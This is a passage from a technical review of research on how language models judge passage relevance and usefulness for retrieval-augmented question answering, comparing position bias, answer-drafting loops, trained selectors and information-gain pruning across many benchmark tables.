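Bito, Ren and He (2026) found a less extreme case of this in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They studied recommendation, where a model ranks films or books for a user, so their results may not carry over exactly to passages. Three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters ranked each list of 25 items twenty times, with the items presented in a different order each time. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated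 ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of item pairs on which two rankings disagree is (1 − τ) ÷ 2.

| Method | Model calls per list | Kendall's τ | Pairs in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.58–0.70 | 15–21% |
| Three shuffled rankings combined | 3 | 0.72–0.80 | 10–14% |
| Choosing the best item, removing it and reshuffling | 25 | 0.76–0.83 | 8–12% |
| STELLA, adapted for lists | up to 10 | 0.06–0.12 | 44–47% |

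(The ranges cover three models and two datasets, and the last column follows from τ.)

Combining three shuffled rankings made the results more consistent, but they still disagreed a good deal. STELLA estimates a model's position bias in advance and corrects for it. It got a relevant item into the top five more often than the other methods, and it largely evened out the effect of position in the cases the researchers plotted. Yet the rankings it produced from different input orders were almost unrelated. STELLA updates its estimates using only the item that the model ranks first, so the order of the rest may be close to arbitrary.

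Frohmann and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with passages. They had models grade twenty passages per prompt and kept those above a cut-off. They then repeated this with the candidates shuffled and measured the overlap between the kept sets, meaning the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. In a second test, the model graded ten passages for a multi-hop question by whether they supported an answer, which is close to judging utility. Another model answered from the top five, and the researchers counted how often a different order changed the answer.

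| Model that grades the passages | NDCG@10, 18 search collections | Overlap of sets kept | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one order | 37.0 | 43.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, average of ten orders | 46.5 | 70.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 44.9 | 65.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, DebiasFirst's method | 45.4 | 75.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, consistency training | 45.9 | 83.5% | 12.5% |
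| GPT-5.4, one order | 46.8 | 70.7% | 9.4% |

The trained versions differ by only one point in ranking quality (NDCG@10), but by 18 points in how much the sets overlap. NDCG@10 depends only on the order of the top ten, whereas a small change in a score near the cut-off can add a passage to a set or remove one.

The consistency training is the researchers' own method, in which the model grades the same list of passages in two orders. Training penalises both the error of a passage's first grade against a reference grade and the difference between its grades in the two orders. The error penalty is essential because a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every passage the same grade. On both tests in the table, the trained model gave more stable results with a single order than the original model did when its grades were averaged over ten orders.

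### Do newer models still show the effect?

The order of the passages does affect language models' verdicts, but it seems to affect large models much less when they answer questions. GPT-5.4, a closed model from early 2026, had the fewest changed answers in the table, but a new order still changed 9.4% of them. GPT-5.4 gave both passages the same grade in nearly half of all pairs, and the share of changed answers rose to 20.0% if the software broke these ties by the passages' order in the prompt. Its overlap of 70.7% may understate its stability, since its grades can vary even when the order stays the same.

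Small open models from 2026 still rank passages differently when given them in a different order. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters ranked 100 passages by repeatedly picking the best and worst of those remaining. Reversing or shuffling the retriever's order lowered NDCG@10 for all three, including Qwen3.5-9B. Only the largest loss, 13.1 points for Llama 3.1-8B with the order reversed, was statistically significant on the 43 questions. Combining the rankings from two orders improved all three models' scores. *ResRank* (2026), which describes a reranker trained together with its retriever, reports an average loss of over six points when the order is reversed.

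For the largest models, most of the recent evidence comes from answering questions rather than judging passages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document at five different points in the list. For English questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, a gap of two points could be mostly chance. Earlier work found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5 when the document was in the middle.

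However, the test was easier than GTI because the other documents were picked at random from the same collection. GTI lists include altered copies of the gold passage. A model that easily finds the only document on the right subject may still be influenced by the order of the passages when several of them give conflicting answers.

Reasoning at length before answering made the accuracy of two DeepSeek models vary less across positions. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these cases and had missed the most relevant document in another 28%. A judge of usefulness also needs to compare documents and find the most relevant one, so reasoning may also make its selections depend less on passage order, but no one has yet repeated the GTI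 position test on a reasoning model.

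## Does answering the question first help the model judge?

Answering the question first should make it easier for a model to recognise a useful passage. If it has concluded that the right to buy started in 1980, it can look for the passage that supports that date, but its answer may be wrong.

### Adding an instruction to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) on the NQ lists from GTI. Before it judged, they told it to either think step by step, give brief reasoning, or answer the question.

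When ChatGPT judged one passage at a time, all three instructions raised its F1. The researchers suggest that they helped because a single passage gives the model so little information. When ChatGPT judged lists, answering the question improved both its selections and its rankings, but asking for brief reasoning cut the F1 of the selections by 11.80%, and asking for step-by-step thinking cut the NDCG@1 of the rankings by 3.01%. These are probably relative changes, like most of the percentages in the paper, in which case F1 fell by about seven points from a score near 60%.

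Zhang and colleagues think that false or irrelevant passages caused errors in the reasoning. They may be right, but answering the question first helped, even though the answer was written from the same list of passages.

They contradict themselves on pairs of passages, writing first that asking for an answer helped in every form and then that none of the instructions helped with pairs. The only pairwise result they give a number for is a 9.37% fall in NDCG@1 when ChatGPT had to give its reasoning. To save money, they tested pairs on only 200 questions. Each score therefore has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so that fall could be partly due to chance.

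### Drafting the answer in a separate step

In these tests, ChatGPT wrote its answer and its judgement in one reply. *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs* separates the two and repeats them in a loop, called ITEM:

1. The model drafts an answer from the passages it last selected. In the first round, it uses all the candidates.
2. The model judges the full list again, with the draft (the pseudo-answer) in the prompt as a reference.
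3. The loop stops when the model selects the same passages twice running, or after three rounds.

In symbols, with q for the question, D for the full list, aₜ for the draft in round t and Uₜ for the selection:

aₜ = LLM(q, Uₜ₋₁)

Uₜ = LLM(q, D, aₜ), where U₀ = D

In a second version, ITEM-AR, the model also re-ranks the list by relevance in each round, after drafting the answer and before selecting. If Rₜ is the list as ranked in round t, the steps after the draft are:

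Rₜ = LLM(q, Rₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Uₜ = LLM(q, Rₜ, aₜ)

Take the question about the right to buy, with ten candidates. Passage 9 is gold, passage 3 is about the manifesto of 1974, and passage 1 is a copy of the gold passage altered to say 1985. A successful run of the basic version might go like this:

| Round | Passages used for the draft | Draft | Passages selected from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 1980, after a promise in the 1974 manifesto | 3, 9 |
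| 2 | 3, 9 | 1980 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1980 | 9 |

The first draft mentions the manifesto, so the model keeps passage 3. The second draft doesn't, so the model drops it. The third round changes nothing and the loop stops. Because the model judges the full list every round, a passage it drops in one can return in the next.

The idea for the loop came from the philosopher Alfred Schutz, who distinguished three kinds of relevance that influence each other: what a person's attention settles on, how past experience helps to interpret it, and what the person then does. In ITEM, these correspond to ranking by relevance, judging utility and answering. The analogy is loose and gives little reason to expect the loop to work for a language model, so ITEM has to be judged by its scores.

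| F1 on the NQ lists from GTI | ChatGPT, list | ChatGPT, single | Llama 3-8B, list | Llama 3-8B, single | Qwen3-8B, list | Qwen3-8B, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 59.37 | 35.31 | 43.38 | 28.55 | 41.82 | 42.30 |
| Answer in the same reply | 66.13 | 37.17 | 47.07 | 39.32 | 47.30 | 43.65 |
| Voting over shuffled lists | 71.17 | – | 49.20 | – | 49.28 | – |
| ITEM, one round | 72.44 | 54.89 | 49.26 | 47.52 | 50.53 | 52.56 |
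| ITEM, up to three rounds | 73.55 | 55.45 | 49.73 | 48.90 | 51.69 | 53.33 |
| ITEM-AR, one round | 74.43 | – | 50.77 | – | 55.72 | – |
| ITEM-AR, up to three rounds | 76.34 | – | 51.22 | – | 56.02 | – |

(Qwen3-8B's option to reason at length was off in all these tests.)

Answering the question first helped all three models, and it helped more as a separate step than in the same reply as the judgment. Most of the gain came in the first round. When ChatGPT judged passages in lists, the first round added 13 points and later rounds added one more. A single round takes two calls, yet it matched or slightly beat voting across six passage orders (the original and five shuffled), which takes six calls.

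The separate step made a much bigger difference with single passages. ChatGPT's F1 was 37.17% when it answered and judged in the same reply, and 54.89% when it drafted the answer first. When it does both in the same reply, the model sees only the passage it is judging. If it is shown the copy that dates the Housing Act to 1985, it will probably answer 1985 and then find that the passage supports its answer. When it drafts the answer first, it uses all ten passages, so it judges the copy against an answer that isn't based on that copy alone.

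Re-ranking also helped, especially for Qwen3-8B, which gained five points in the first round. By the time the model selects, a gold passage is usually near the top of the list, so part of the gain could come from a preference for early passages. The researchers didn't test for this.

They also tried having the model list the information needed to answer the question, without giving an answer. This worked less well for ChatGPT, with an F1 of 68.92% after one round, against 72.44% with a definite answer. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods worked about equally well.

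### Does it work on ordinary search results?

GTI lists suit this method unusually well because a model with a correct draft answer can look for the one passage that contains it.

The other two collections are a harder test because their lists contain only search results, with no altered copies. One combines questions from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning Tracks. The other, WebAP, has questions that need answers of a sentence or more. The researchers gave the models twenty passages per question and compared methods that judge the whole list.

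| F1 | TREC, ChatGPT | TREC, Mistral-7B | TREC, Llama 3-8B | WebAP, ChatGPT | WebAP, Mistral-7B | WebAP, Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 55.19 | 45.67 | 49.39 | 28.43 | 20.79 | 21.79 |
| Answer in the same reply | 57.49 | 54.10 | 52.83 | 30.50 | 27.94 | 26.99 |
| Voting over shuffled lists | 60.49 | 52.31 | 52.68 | 31.49 | 30.16 | 28.97 |
| ITEM, one round | 62.52 | 53.78 | 53.66 | 36.89 | 29.76 | 27.50 |
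| ITEM, up to three rounds | 63.18 | 54.86 | 56.03 | 39.57 | 31.65 | 29.32 |

ITEM with three rounds scored highest in every column, and for ChatGPT on WebAP it beat voting by eight points. The margins are small for the two open models. Mistral-7B scored 54.10% on TREC with one call that asked for an answer and a selection together, and 54.86% with up to six calls. The TREC set has fewer than a hundred questions, too few for that difference to be meaningful.

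The draft answer mainly made ChatGPT more selective. On WebAP, its precision rose from 17% with the plain prompt to 29% with three rounds of ITEM, while its recall fell from 83% to 61%. Many passages could plausibly help with an open question, but fewer support a particular answer to it.

More rounds don't reliably improve the score. On WebAP, Mistral-7B scored 29.8% with either one round or a limit of two, 31.7% with the published limit of three, and 29.0% with a limit of four. The researchers recommend two rounds for factual questions and three for the rest. They also tried stopping the loop when two consecutive drafts were similar enough, but the right threshold seemed to vary with the model and the collection.

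None of this shows what ITEM does when a search fails, because the researchers added a useful passage whenever the top twenty results had none. Without a useful passage, the model would have to draft its answer from useless passages or memory, then look for support in those same passages.

A ranking experiment isolated the draft's effect more cleanly by adding a drafted answer to RankGPT's relevance prompt and changing almost nothing else. On the NQ lists, this raised NDCG@5 by about seven points for ChatGPT and four for Llama 3-8B. On the TREC questions, Mistral-7B gained only 1.5 points. With three rounds of ranking by utility, ChatGPT reached 87.48% on the NQ lists, about ten points more than with RankGPT's own prompt.

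Better selections had less effect on the answers. With real search results for NQ, ChatGPT's answers matched the reference exactly 48.52% of the time with a plain selection and 49.69% with three rounds of ITEM. Llama 3-8B did slightly better with all ten passages (50.96%) than with ITEM's selection (50.27%).

### Smaller gains on SpecUBench

SpecUBench also compares judgements with and without a draft, in what amounts to a single round of ITEM.

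| Overall F1 | Single, no draft | Single, with draft | List, no draft | List, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.90 | 47.44 | 48.40 | 49.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.13 | 46.06 | 53.23 | 53.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.32 | 47.02 | 52.88 | 54.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.81 | 43.85 | 50.83 | 50.79 |

When the models judged passages one at a time, drafting an answer first added five to six points for the two larger models and less than two for the smaller ones. When they judged lists of passages, it added at most 1.4 points, and nothing for Qwen3-32B. The NDCG@5 of their rankings rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

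Lists gained a lot from drafts on GTI, even though a draft should help less when the model already sees every passage. Qwen3-8B gained almost nine points from one draft on GTI's NQ lists, but less than one on SpecUBench. One likely reason is that GTI includes altered copies of passages, and a correct draft helps the model tell the original from the copies. Another is that the model can draft some of GTI's answers from memory and then look for them in the list. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered about a quarter of NQ questions correctly with no passages. SpecUBench scores only questions that the model got wrong without passages, so a correct draft nearly always has to come from the passages. A working system gets both kinds of question, so its gain would probably fall between the two.

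### What happens when the draft is wrong?

Judging passages against an answer drawn from those same passages is somewhat circular. Suppose the model's first draft answer to the right-to-buy question is 1985. The model then selects passage 1, the altered copy, because it supports 1985. In the second round, the model drafts its answer from passage 1 alone, gets 1985 again and selects the same passage. The loop then stops, because it checks only whether the selection has changed. The gold passage was in the list both times, but the model didn't use it for the second draft.

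The average scores can't rule this out. If drafts are right for 70% of questions, and a right draft adds 20 points while a wrong one takes away 20, the average still rises by 8 points. ITEM's published scores don't separate questions with right drafts from those with wrong ones.

SpecUBench allows a rough check, because the quality of the drafts varies a great deal between its collections. Zhang and colleagues report how often two of the models answered correctly from all twenty passages on questions they had got wrong without any. The drafts came from the same passages, so they were probably right about as often. (On the questions that count towards F1, they were probably right more often, because each of those has at least one useful passage.)

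| Collection | Model | Correct answers from all twenty passages | Change in F1 from the draft, single | Change in F1 from the draft, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 70% | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 78% | +5.5 | +1.8 |
| FEVER | Llama 3.1-8B | 69% | −7.8 | +0.6 |
| FEVER | Qwen3-8B | 77% | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| MS MARCO-FQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 31% | +6.9 | +3.0 |
| MS MARCO-FQA | Qwen3-8B | 35% | +3.9 | +2.7 |
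| 2WikiQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 25% | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| 2WikiQA | Qwen3-8B | 24% | +0.6 | +0.2 |

If wrong drafts did a lot of damage, drafts should help least where most of them are wrong. The results for 2WikiQA fit this prediction, but on MS MARCO-FQA the draft helped lists more than on any other collection, even though only about a third of the answers were right. The one large loss was on FEVER, where most answers were right. A draft for FEVER may be little more than a verdict on whether a claim is true, which gives the model nothing specific to look for in a passage.

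A wrong draft may still point to the right kind of passage. If the model drafts 1979 as the date of the right to buy scheme, it can still look for a passage that dates the scheme, as the gold passage does. ITEM's prompt for single passages relies on this, with a warning that the draft "may not be the correct answer" but shows what a correct one would look like. On the TREC questions, the warning raised Mistral-7B's F1 with single passages by one to two points. It made no real difference with lists, so the researchers left it out of those prompts.

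A method that depends entirely on the drafted answer is more vulnerable to errors in it. *Likelihood ranking*, which Zhang and colleagues also tested on SpecUBench, gives the model one passage at a time, calculates how probable the draft is given that passage, and ranks the passages by that probability. If the draft is wrong, a passage that supports the error will tend to rank first.

On TriviaQA, where drafts are mostly right, likelihood ranking beat the rankings that the models wrote out with a draft by 1.5 to 8.5 points of NDCG@5. On MS MARCO-FQA, it did worse than the written rankings for all four models, and worse than the retriever's original order for the three Qwen3 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that likelihood ranking is more sensitive to draft quality. 2WikiQA doesn't fit this pattern as well. Likelihood ranking did best there for the two larger Qwen3 models, although the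 two models in the table above answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

The circularity is a risk, but these results don't suggest that it usually outweighs the benefit when the model also reads the passages and makes its own judgement. The results may understate the risk for some systems, because the false copies in a GTI list mostly contradict one another, which leaves no single error with much support. On the web, several pages may repeat the same mistake, and a model that drafts its answer from them could easily adopt it and then select every page that repeats it.

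### Models that reason at length

The finding that reasoning harms judgements of lists came from asking a 2023 model for a few words of explanation. Newer models are trained to reason at length before they reply. Qwen3-8B, the only such model with GTI scores, did much better with its reasoning switched on but took far longer.

| Qwen3-8B on the NQ lists | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
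| Plain prompt | 41.82 | 0.4 |
| Voting over shuffled lists | 49.28 | 9.2 |
| ITEM-AR, one round | 55.72 | 3.3 |
| ITEM-AR, up to three rounds | 56.02 | 7.1 |
| Plain prompt with reasoning on | 55.96 | 31.2 |

ITEM-AR without reasoning scored the same as the plain prompt with reasoning, in less than a quarter of the time. With one round, ITEM-AR took about a tenth of the time and scored only 0.2 points lower. The two methods may work similarly, since a model that reasons about which passages help answer a question is likely to try out an answer along the way. Because of the cost, the researchers tested reasoning only with the plain list prompt, so their results don't show whether drafting an answer first would help a model that already reasons, or whether reasoning would help as much when the model judges passages one at a time.

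Most work on reasoning and passages concerns relevance. *ReasonRank* (2025), for example, describes a model trained to write out its reasoning and then rank a whole list of passages by relevance.

For models that score one passage at a time, reasoning first can make rankings worse. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) compared rerankers that reason with versions that don't, on MS MARCO and on BRIGHT, a collection of questions that take reasoning to match with the right documents. Even rerankers trained to reason could rank passages better without the reasoning step, although the step made them better at deciding whether a passage was relevant. This is probably because reasoning pushed their scores towards the extremes, which makes it harder to place a passage that partly answers the question between one that answers it fully and one that doesn't answer it at all.

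ChatGPT's results were similarly split on GTI, where step-by-step thinking improved its yes/no judgements of single passages but slightly worsened its rankings of lists. Reasoning may therefore help a system more when it only has to decide which passages to keep than when it has to rank them.

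## Do better judgements lead to better answers?

Picking better passages is only worthwhile if it improves the answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the GTU test on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and Vicuna-13B. Each model answered questions using the passages it had picked from ten search results. When a model ranked the passages instead of selecting a subset, the researchers kept only as many top-ranked passages as a selected set contained, so that neither method had the advantage of supplying more text.

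| Passages used for the answer | NQ, ChatGPT (F1) | NQ, Vicuna-13B (F1) | MSMARCO-QA, ChatGPT (ROUGE-L) | MSMARCO-QA, Vicuna-13B (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.55 | 25.09 | 29.78 | 27.41 |
| All ten | 57.00 | 36.84 | 35.07 | 29.69 |
| Relevance, subset from the list | 57.30 | 36.26 | 35.11 | 30.55 |
| Relevance, top of the ranked list | 57.14 | 36.37 | 35.41 | 30.45 |
| Utility, one passage at a time | 56.59 | 36.58 | 34.51 | 30.26 |
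| Utility, pairs | 62.06 | 38.31 | 34.86 | 30.98 |
| Utility, subset from the list | 58.01 | 39.07 | 35.68 | 31.00 |
| Utility, top of the ranked list | 58.76 | 37.86 | 35.62 | 30.71 |
| Utility, vote over ten shuffled lists | 59.66 | 40.56 | 36.00 | 31.59 |
| Gold passages only | 76.86 | 52.19 | 51.07 | 48.95 |

On NQ, selecting useful passages from the list raised ChatGPT's F1 by one point over using all ten. Using only the gold passages raised it by almost 20 points, so selection achieved about 5% of that gain. On MSMARCO-QA, it achieved about 4%.

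The choice of criterion mattered even less. Utility selection beat relevance selection by only 0.7 points on NQ, although the same two prompts had differed by 15 points of F1 when ChatGPT looked for gold passages in the GTI lists. Those lists contained altered copies of the gold passage. Ordinary search results don't, so being good at rejecting such copies helps a judge less here.

Pairwise judging did best on NQ, closing about a quarter of ChatGPT's gap. Contrary to the paper's summary, it beat the vote over ten shuffled lists (k-sampling), but the share of answers that matched the reference exactly was only 49.97% against 49.49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Its F1 score of 62.06 may be a misprint, because it is 12.1 points above exact match, while the difference is 10.0 to 10.5 points in every other row where ChatGPT had passages. Pairwise judging also did worse than using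 all ten passages for ChatGPT on MSMARCO-QA, and worse than k-sampling for Vicuna-13B on both collections.

Vicuna-13B's results suggest that some of the benefit comes from giving the model fewer passages. Its pairwise rankings were close to chance on the GTI lists, yet its answers on NQ improved by 1.5 points when it used its pairwise choices instead of all ten passages. If it usually picked the first passage of each pair, and the pairs followed the retriever's order, it would have kept the retriever's top few passages, just as a fixed cut-off would have done without judging usefulness.

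### Qwen3-8B chooses its own passages

The models of 2023 may have been too weak to gain much from their own choices. In a newer comparison from SpecUBench, Qwen3-8B answered 39,816 questions from all twenty retrieved passages and then from only those it had selected as useful. When selecting, it saw all twenty passages and an answer it had drafted. Overall accuracy rose from 59.88% to 61.40%, a statistically significant gain but only 1.5 points.

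Zhang and colleagues report the results separately for questions that the model got wrong without passages and questions that it got right.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-8B | Wrong unaided: all twenty | Wrong unaided: own selection | Right unaided: all twenty | Right unaided: own selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 49.30 | 49.81 | 86.16 | 85.02 |
| HotpotQA | 28.65 | 30.24 | 85.30 | 86.18 |
| TriviaQA | 77.64 | 78.83 | 94.48 | 94.14 |
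| MS MARCO-FQA | 34.73 | 34.36 | 80.68 | 78.71 |
| FEVER | 77.32 | 78.03 | 95.99 | 95.95 |
| 2WikiQA | 23.73 | 28.44 | 70.57 | 72.79 |

About 85% of the overall gain came from 2WikiQA and most of the rest from HotpotQA, based on the accuracies and the number of questions in each collection. On the four collections that aren't multi-hop, selection made almost no difference on average. Llama 3.1-8B also gained little overall, going from 58.63% to 59.46%, but it gained most on HotpotQA and FEVER. It gained almost nothing on 2WikiQA, where seeing the whole list had barely improved its judgements.

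The right-hand columns show how much harm passages can do. They cover only questions the model can answer unaided, so its accuracy without any passages would be about 100%. With all twenty passages, it got almost 30% of these 2WikiQA questions wrong. Selecting no passages would often be best for such questions, but the models tend to select some.

When Qwen3-8B judged passages one at a time (pointwise selection), its accuracy on the 2WikiQA questions it could already answer unaided rose further, to 78.32%. But accuracy fell from 23.73% to 17.42% on the questions it couldn't answer unaided, and from 77.32% to 60.65% on the FEVER claims it had got wrong unaided. With pointwise selection, Llama 3.1-8B's overall accuracy was 57.52%, lower than when it used all twenty passages. So stricter selection can protect answers the model already gets right, but it can also remove evidence the model needs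 for the others.

### Training a small model to select

Running a large model over a long list takes a lot of compute, so most of these tests stop at ten or twenty passages and miss a good passage ranked 60th. Zhang and colleagues trained their small utility selector, UtilityQwen, to process longer lists with little compute.

For each training question, Qwen3-32B read the top twenty BM25 results, wrote an answer and listed the useful passages. UtilityQwen learned to produce both the answer and the list. It needs to draft answers because, in a working system, it judges passages using its own draft as a reference.

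It then goes through a hundred passages in windows of twenty. RankGPT starts at the bottom of the retriever's list and moves up, but UtilityQwen starts at the top, since a draft based on the worst passages would probably mislead it:

1. The model reads passages 1 to 20, drafts an answer and selects the useful passages, which go into a pool.
2. The next window contains up to ten passages from the front of the pool, and unread passages fill the remaining places.
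3. The model drafts a new answer and selects again. Its new choices go to the front of the pool, and the software removes duplicates.
4. The process repeats until the model has read all hundred passages. The pool is the final selection.

If the model has selected only two passages so far, the second window has room for 18 new ones. At that rate, it would finish in six windows, whereas RankGPT's method always takes nine. But a passage stays in the pool even if the model doesn't select it in later windows, so an early mistake can go uncorrected.

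For RankQwen, the relevance ranker of the same size, the researchers tried eight cut-offs from 5 to 100 passages. The table gives the F1 of the answers produced with RankQwen's best cut-off (in brackets) and with UtilityQwen's selection. BGE is a dense retriever.

| Retriever and answering model | HotpotQA, RankQwen | HotpotQA, UtilityQwen | NQ, RankQwen | NQ, UtilityQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, Llama 3.1-8B | 49.68 (5) | 53.56 | 59.93 (5) | 60.86 |
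| BGE, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.25 (40) | 55.73 | 60.56 (15) | 60.95 |
| BM25, Llama 3.1-8B | 48.97 (5) | 50.57 | 56.61 (5) | 56.83 |
| BM25, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.53 (5) | 52.57 | 57.07 (10) | 57.00 |

UtilityQwen's lead on HotpotQA ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 points, while the two methods were about equal on NQ's simpler questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-hop questions needing passages that complement each other, which ranking by relevance doesn't select for.

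Another possible explanation is that UtilityQwen supplied fewer passages. Its precision and recall imply that it selected about 2.2 per HotpotQA question with the BGE retriever, while the lowest cut-off for RankQwen was five. Llama 3.1-8B did best at that cut-off, so it might have done better still with two or three passages. This matters less for Qwen2.5-7B, whose F1 with BGE hardly changed between 5 and 40 passages but was 1.5 points higher with UtilityQwen's selection. The selector is probably better for multi-hop questions, but a lower cut-off for RankQwen might have reduced the selector's lead with Llama.

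UtilityQwen selected more passages for NQ (at least 3.7 per question with BM25) than for HotpotQA, whose multi-hop questions might be expected to need more. This may be because many Wikipedia passages can answer a simple question, whereas the evidence for a HotpotQA question is in two particular articles.

Selection was also much faster than ranking. On HotpotQA, UtilityQwen took 3.4 hours and RankQwen 11.2 hours on the same eight graphics processors. Selection used fewer windows (6.4 on average instead of 9), but that explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from shorter outputs, since a ranker has to write out all twenty numbers in every window. Even Qwen3-32B took 6.9 hours to select, less than the smaller RankQwen took to rank.

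A stronger judge made a larger difference. Llama 3.1-8B's answers on HotpotQA reached an F1 of 59.20% when Qwen3-32B selected the passages itself, compared with 52.03% when Llama was given the top five from Qwen3-32B's relevance ranking. This seven-point gain is the largest in these comparisons, though it has the same problem with the lowest cut-off.

### When ranking scores and answers disagree

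Two judges with similar NDCG can clearly differ in how much they improve answers, so comparing judges by NDCG may not be enough to choose between them without generating answers. In SpecUBench, Qwen3-8B's written rankings had an NDCG@5 of 64.57% and its likelihood rankings had 63.80%, against 52.11% for the retriever. When the model answered from the top five passages, the written rankings improved its accuracy over the retriever's top five by 2.8 points, and the likelihood rankings by only 0.6. The NDCG and accuracy scores cover different questions, because NDCG leaves out those with no gold passage.

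Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, argue that the problem is more general. They propose *Information Gain Pruning* (IGP), which keeps a passage if it makes the answering model more certain. The method needs neither gold labels nor a prompt that asks about usefulness:

1. The model starts to answer the question with no passages, writing up to 32 tokens. At each token, the software takes the 128 likeliest candidates and measures how evenly the probability is spread over them.
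2. The model does the same again with one passage in the prompt, and repeats this for every candidate passage.
3. The software ranks the passages by how much they lowered the uncertainty, removes those below a threshold, and passes at most M of the rest to the model for its final answer.

In symbols, if pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t, rescaled so that the K = 128 likeliest tokens sum to 1, then the uncertainty over T steps is

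NU = (1/T) × Σₜ [−Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)] ÷ log K

and the information gain of passage d for question q is

IG(d, q) = NU(q) − NU(q | d)

NU is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one candidate at every token, and 1 if all 128 candidates are always equally likely. Suppose it is 0.30 for the question about the right to buy and falls to 0.22 when the model is also given the gold passage. The gain of 0.08 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the passage is kept.

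Song and colleagues compared ranking scores with answers on 2,724 NQ questions, using the top five BM25 results for each. They changed only how the system ordered or filtered the five passages, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the answers.

| Method | NDCG@1 | Answer F1, one passage | NDCG@5 | Answer F1, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's order | 5.19 | 17.61 | 8.16 | 22.98 |
| BGE | 9.04 | 21.72 | 9.96 | 23.12 |
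| Cross-encoder | 9.18 | 22.08 | 10.08 | 22.95 |
| Yes/no prompt | 5.42 | 19.10 | 8.26 | 23.14 |
| Query likelihood | 5.91 | 18.98 | 8.45 | 23.29 |
| IGP, threshold 0 | 7.16 | 24.00 | 8.41 | 25.35 |
| IGP, threshold 0.05 | 4.17 | 26.10 | 4.64 | 26.75 |

(A cross-encoder is a small model trained to score a question and a passage together. Query likelihood ranks passages by how probable they make the question.)

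IGP with the higher threshold had the worst NDCG but produced the best answers. The Spearman correlation between NDCG and answer F1 is about 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with five, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree completely and −1 means one reverses the other. Song and colleagues conclude that relevance scores are a poor guide to answer quality, especially when the model reads several passages, because passages that repeat or mildly contradict each other make its answer less stable.

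The correlations are weak evidence for this. They come from seven methods, and the two versions of IGP affect them strongly. Without those two, the correlation with one passage is 0.9, so among the ordinary methods, better ranking did go with better answers. With five passages, the ordinary methods all gave the model the same five passages in different orders. Their answer scores differed by at most 0.34 points, so there was almost no difference for NDCG to predict. The NDCG scores are also very low, either because a marked gold passage was among the five candidates for only about a tenth of the questions or because the labels missed many good passages.

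IGP's advantage may also come more from leaving passages out than from choosing good ones. Across five collections, the average prompt had 217 tokens with one BM25 passage and 837 with five, which works out to about 155 tokens per passage and 62 for everything else. When IGP used the higher threshold and kept at most one passage, the average fell to 115 tokens, so only about one prompt in three could have contained a passage. In the rest, IGP had apparently removed every candidate and the model answered from memory. This would also explain the low NDCG, since an empty list scores zero.

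Removing bad passages improves answers. With a limit of five passages, IGP raised average F1 over the five collections from 28.8% to 32.2% with BM25 and from 23.6% to 28.2% with a dense retriever. Sorting by information gain without removing anything made no difference with BM25 and slightly lowered the score with the dense retriever. IGP also cut the length of the final prompt by more than three-quarters, though that figure leaves out the extra calls needed to score every candidate. Unlike many of the other methods, IGP can reject a whole list. But Song and colleagues include no run in which the model never sees a passage, so it is unclear how often IGP beats answering without any passages.

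A passage can also score highly by making the model confident in a wrong answer. For example, an altered passage that plainly dates the Housing Act to 1985 could make the model very confident in that incorrect year. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding checks on sources or on the finished answer.

Other papers from 2026 differ on whether retrieval scores predict answer quality. *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage* (2026) scored retrieval by *nuggets*, the separate facts that a full answer should contain, and found that these scores reliably predicted output quality. The link was strongest when the search and the answer had the same goal, and it could weaken in more complex systems. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), however, reranking was among the components that most affected the ranking score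 NDCG@10, but other components had the most effect on whether the retrieved text supported the answer. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) reports that evaluators can disagree about whether answers improve even when filtering keeps the useful evidence.

A nugget score measures how much of the needed information the search found, while NDCG on NQ mostly measures how high one marked passage ranked. It makes sense that the nugget score would better predict answer quality, particularly for long answers.

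### Why the gains are small

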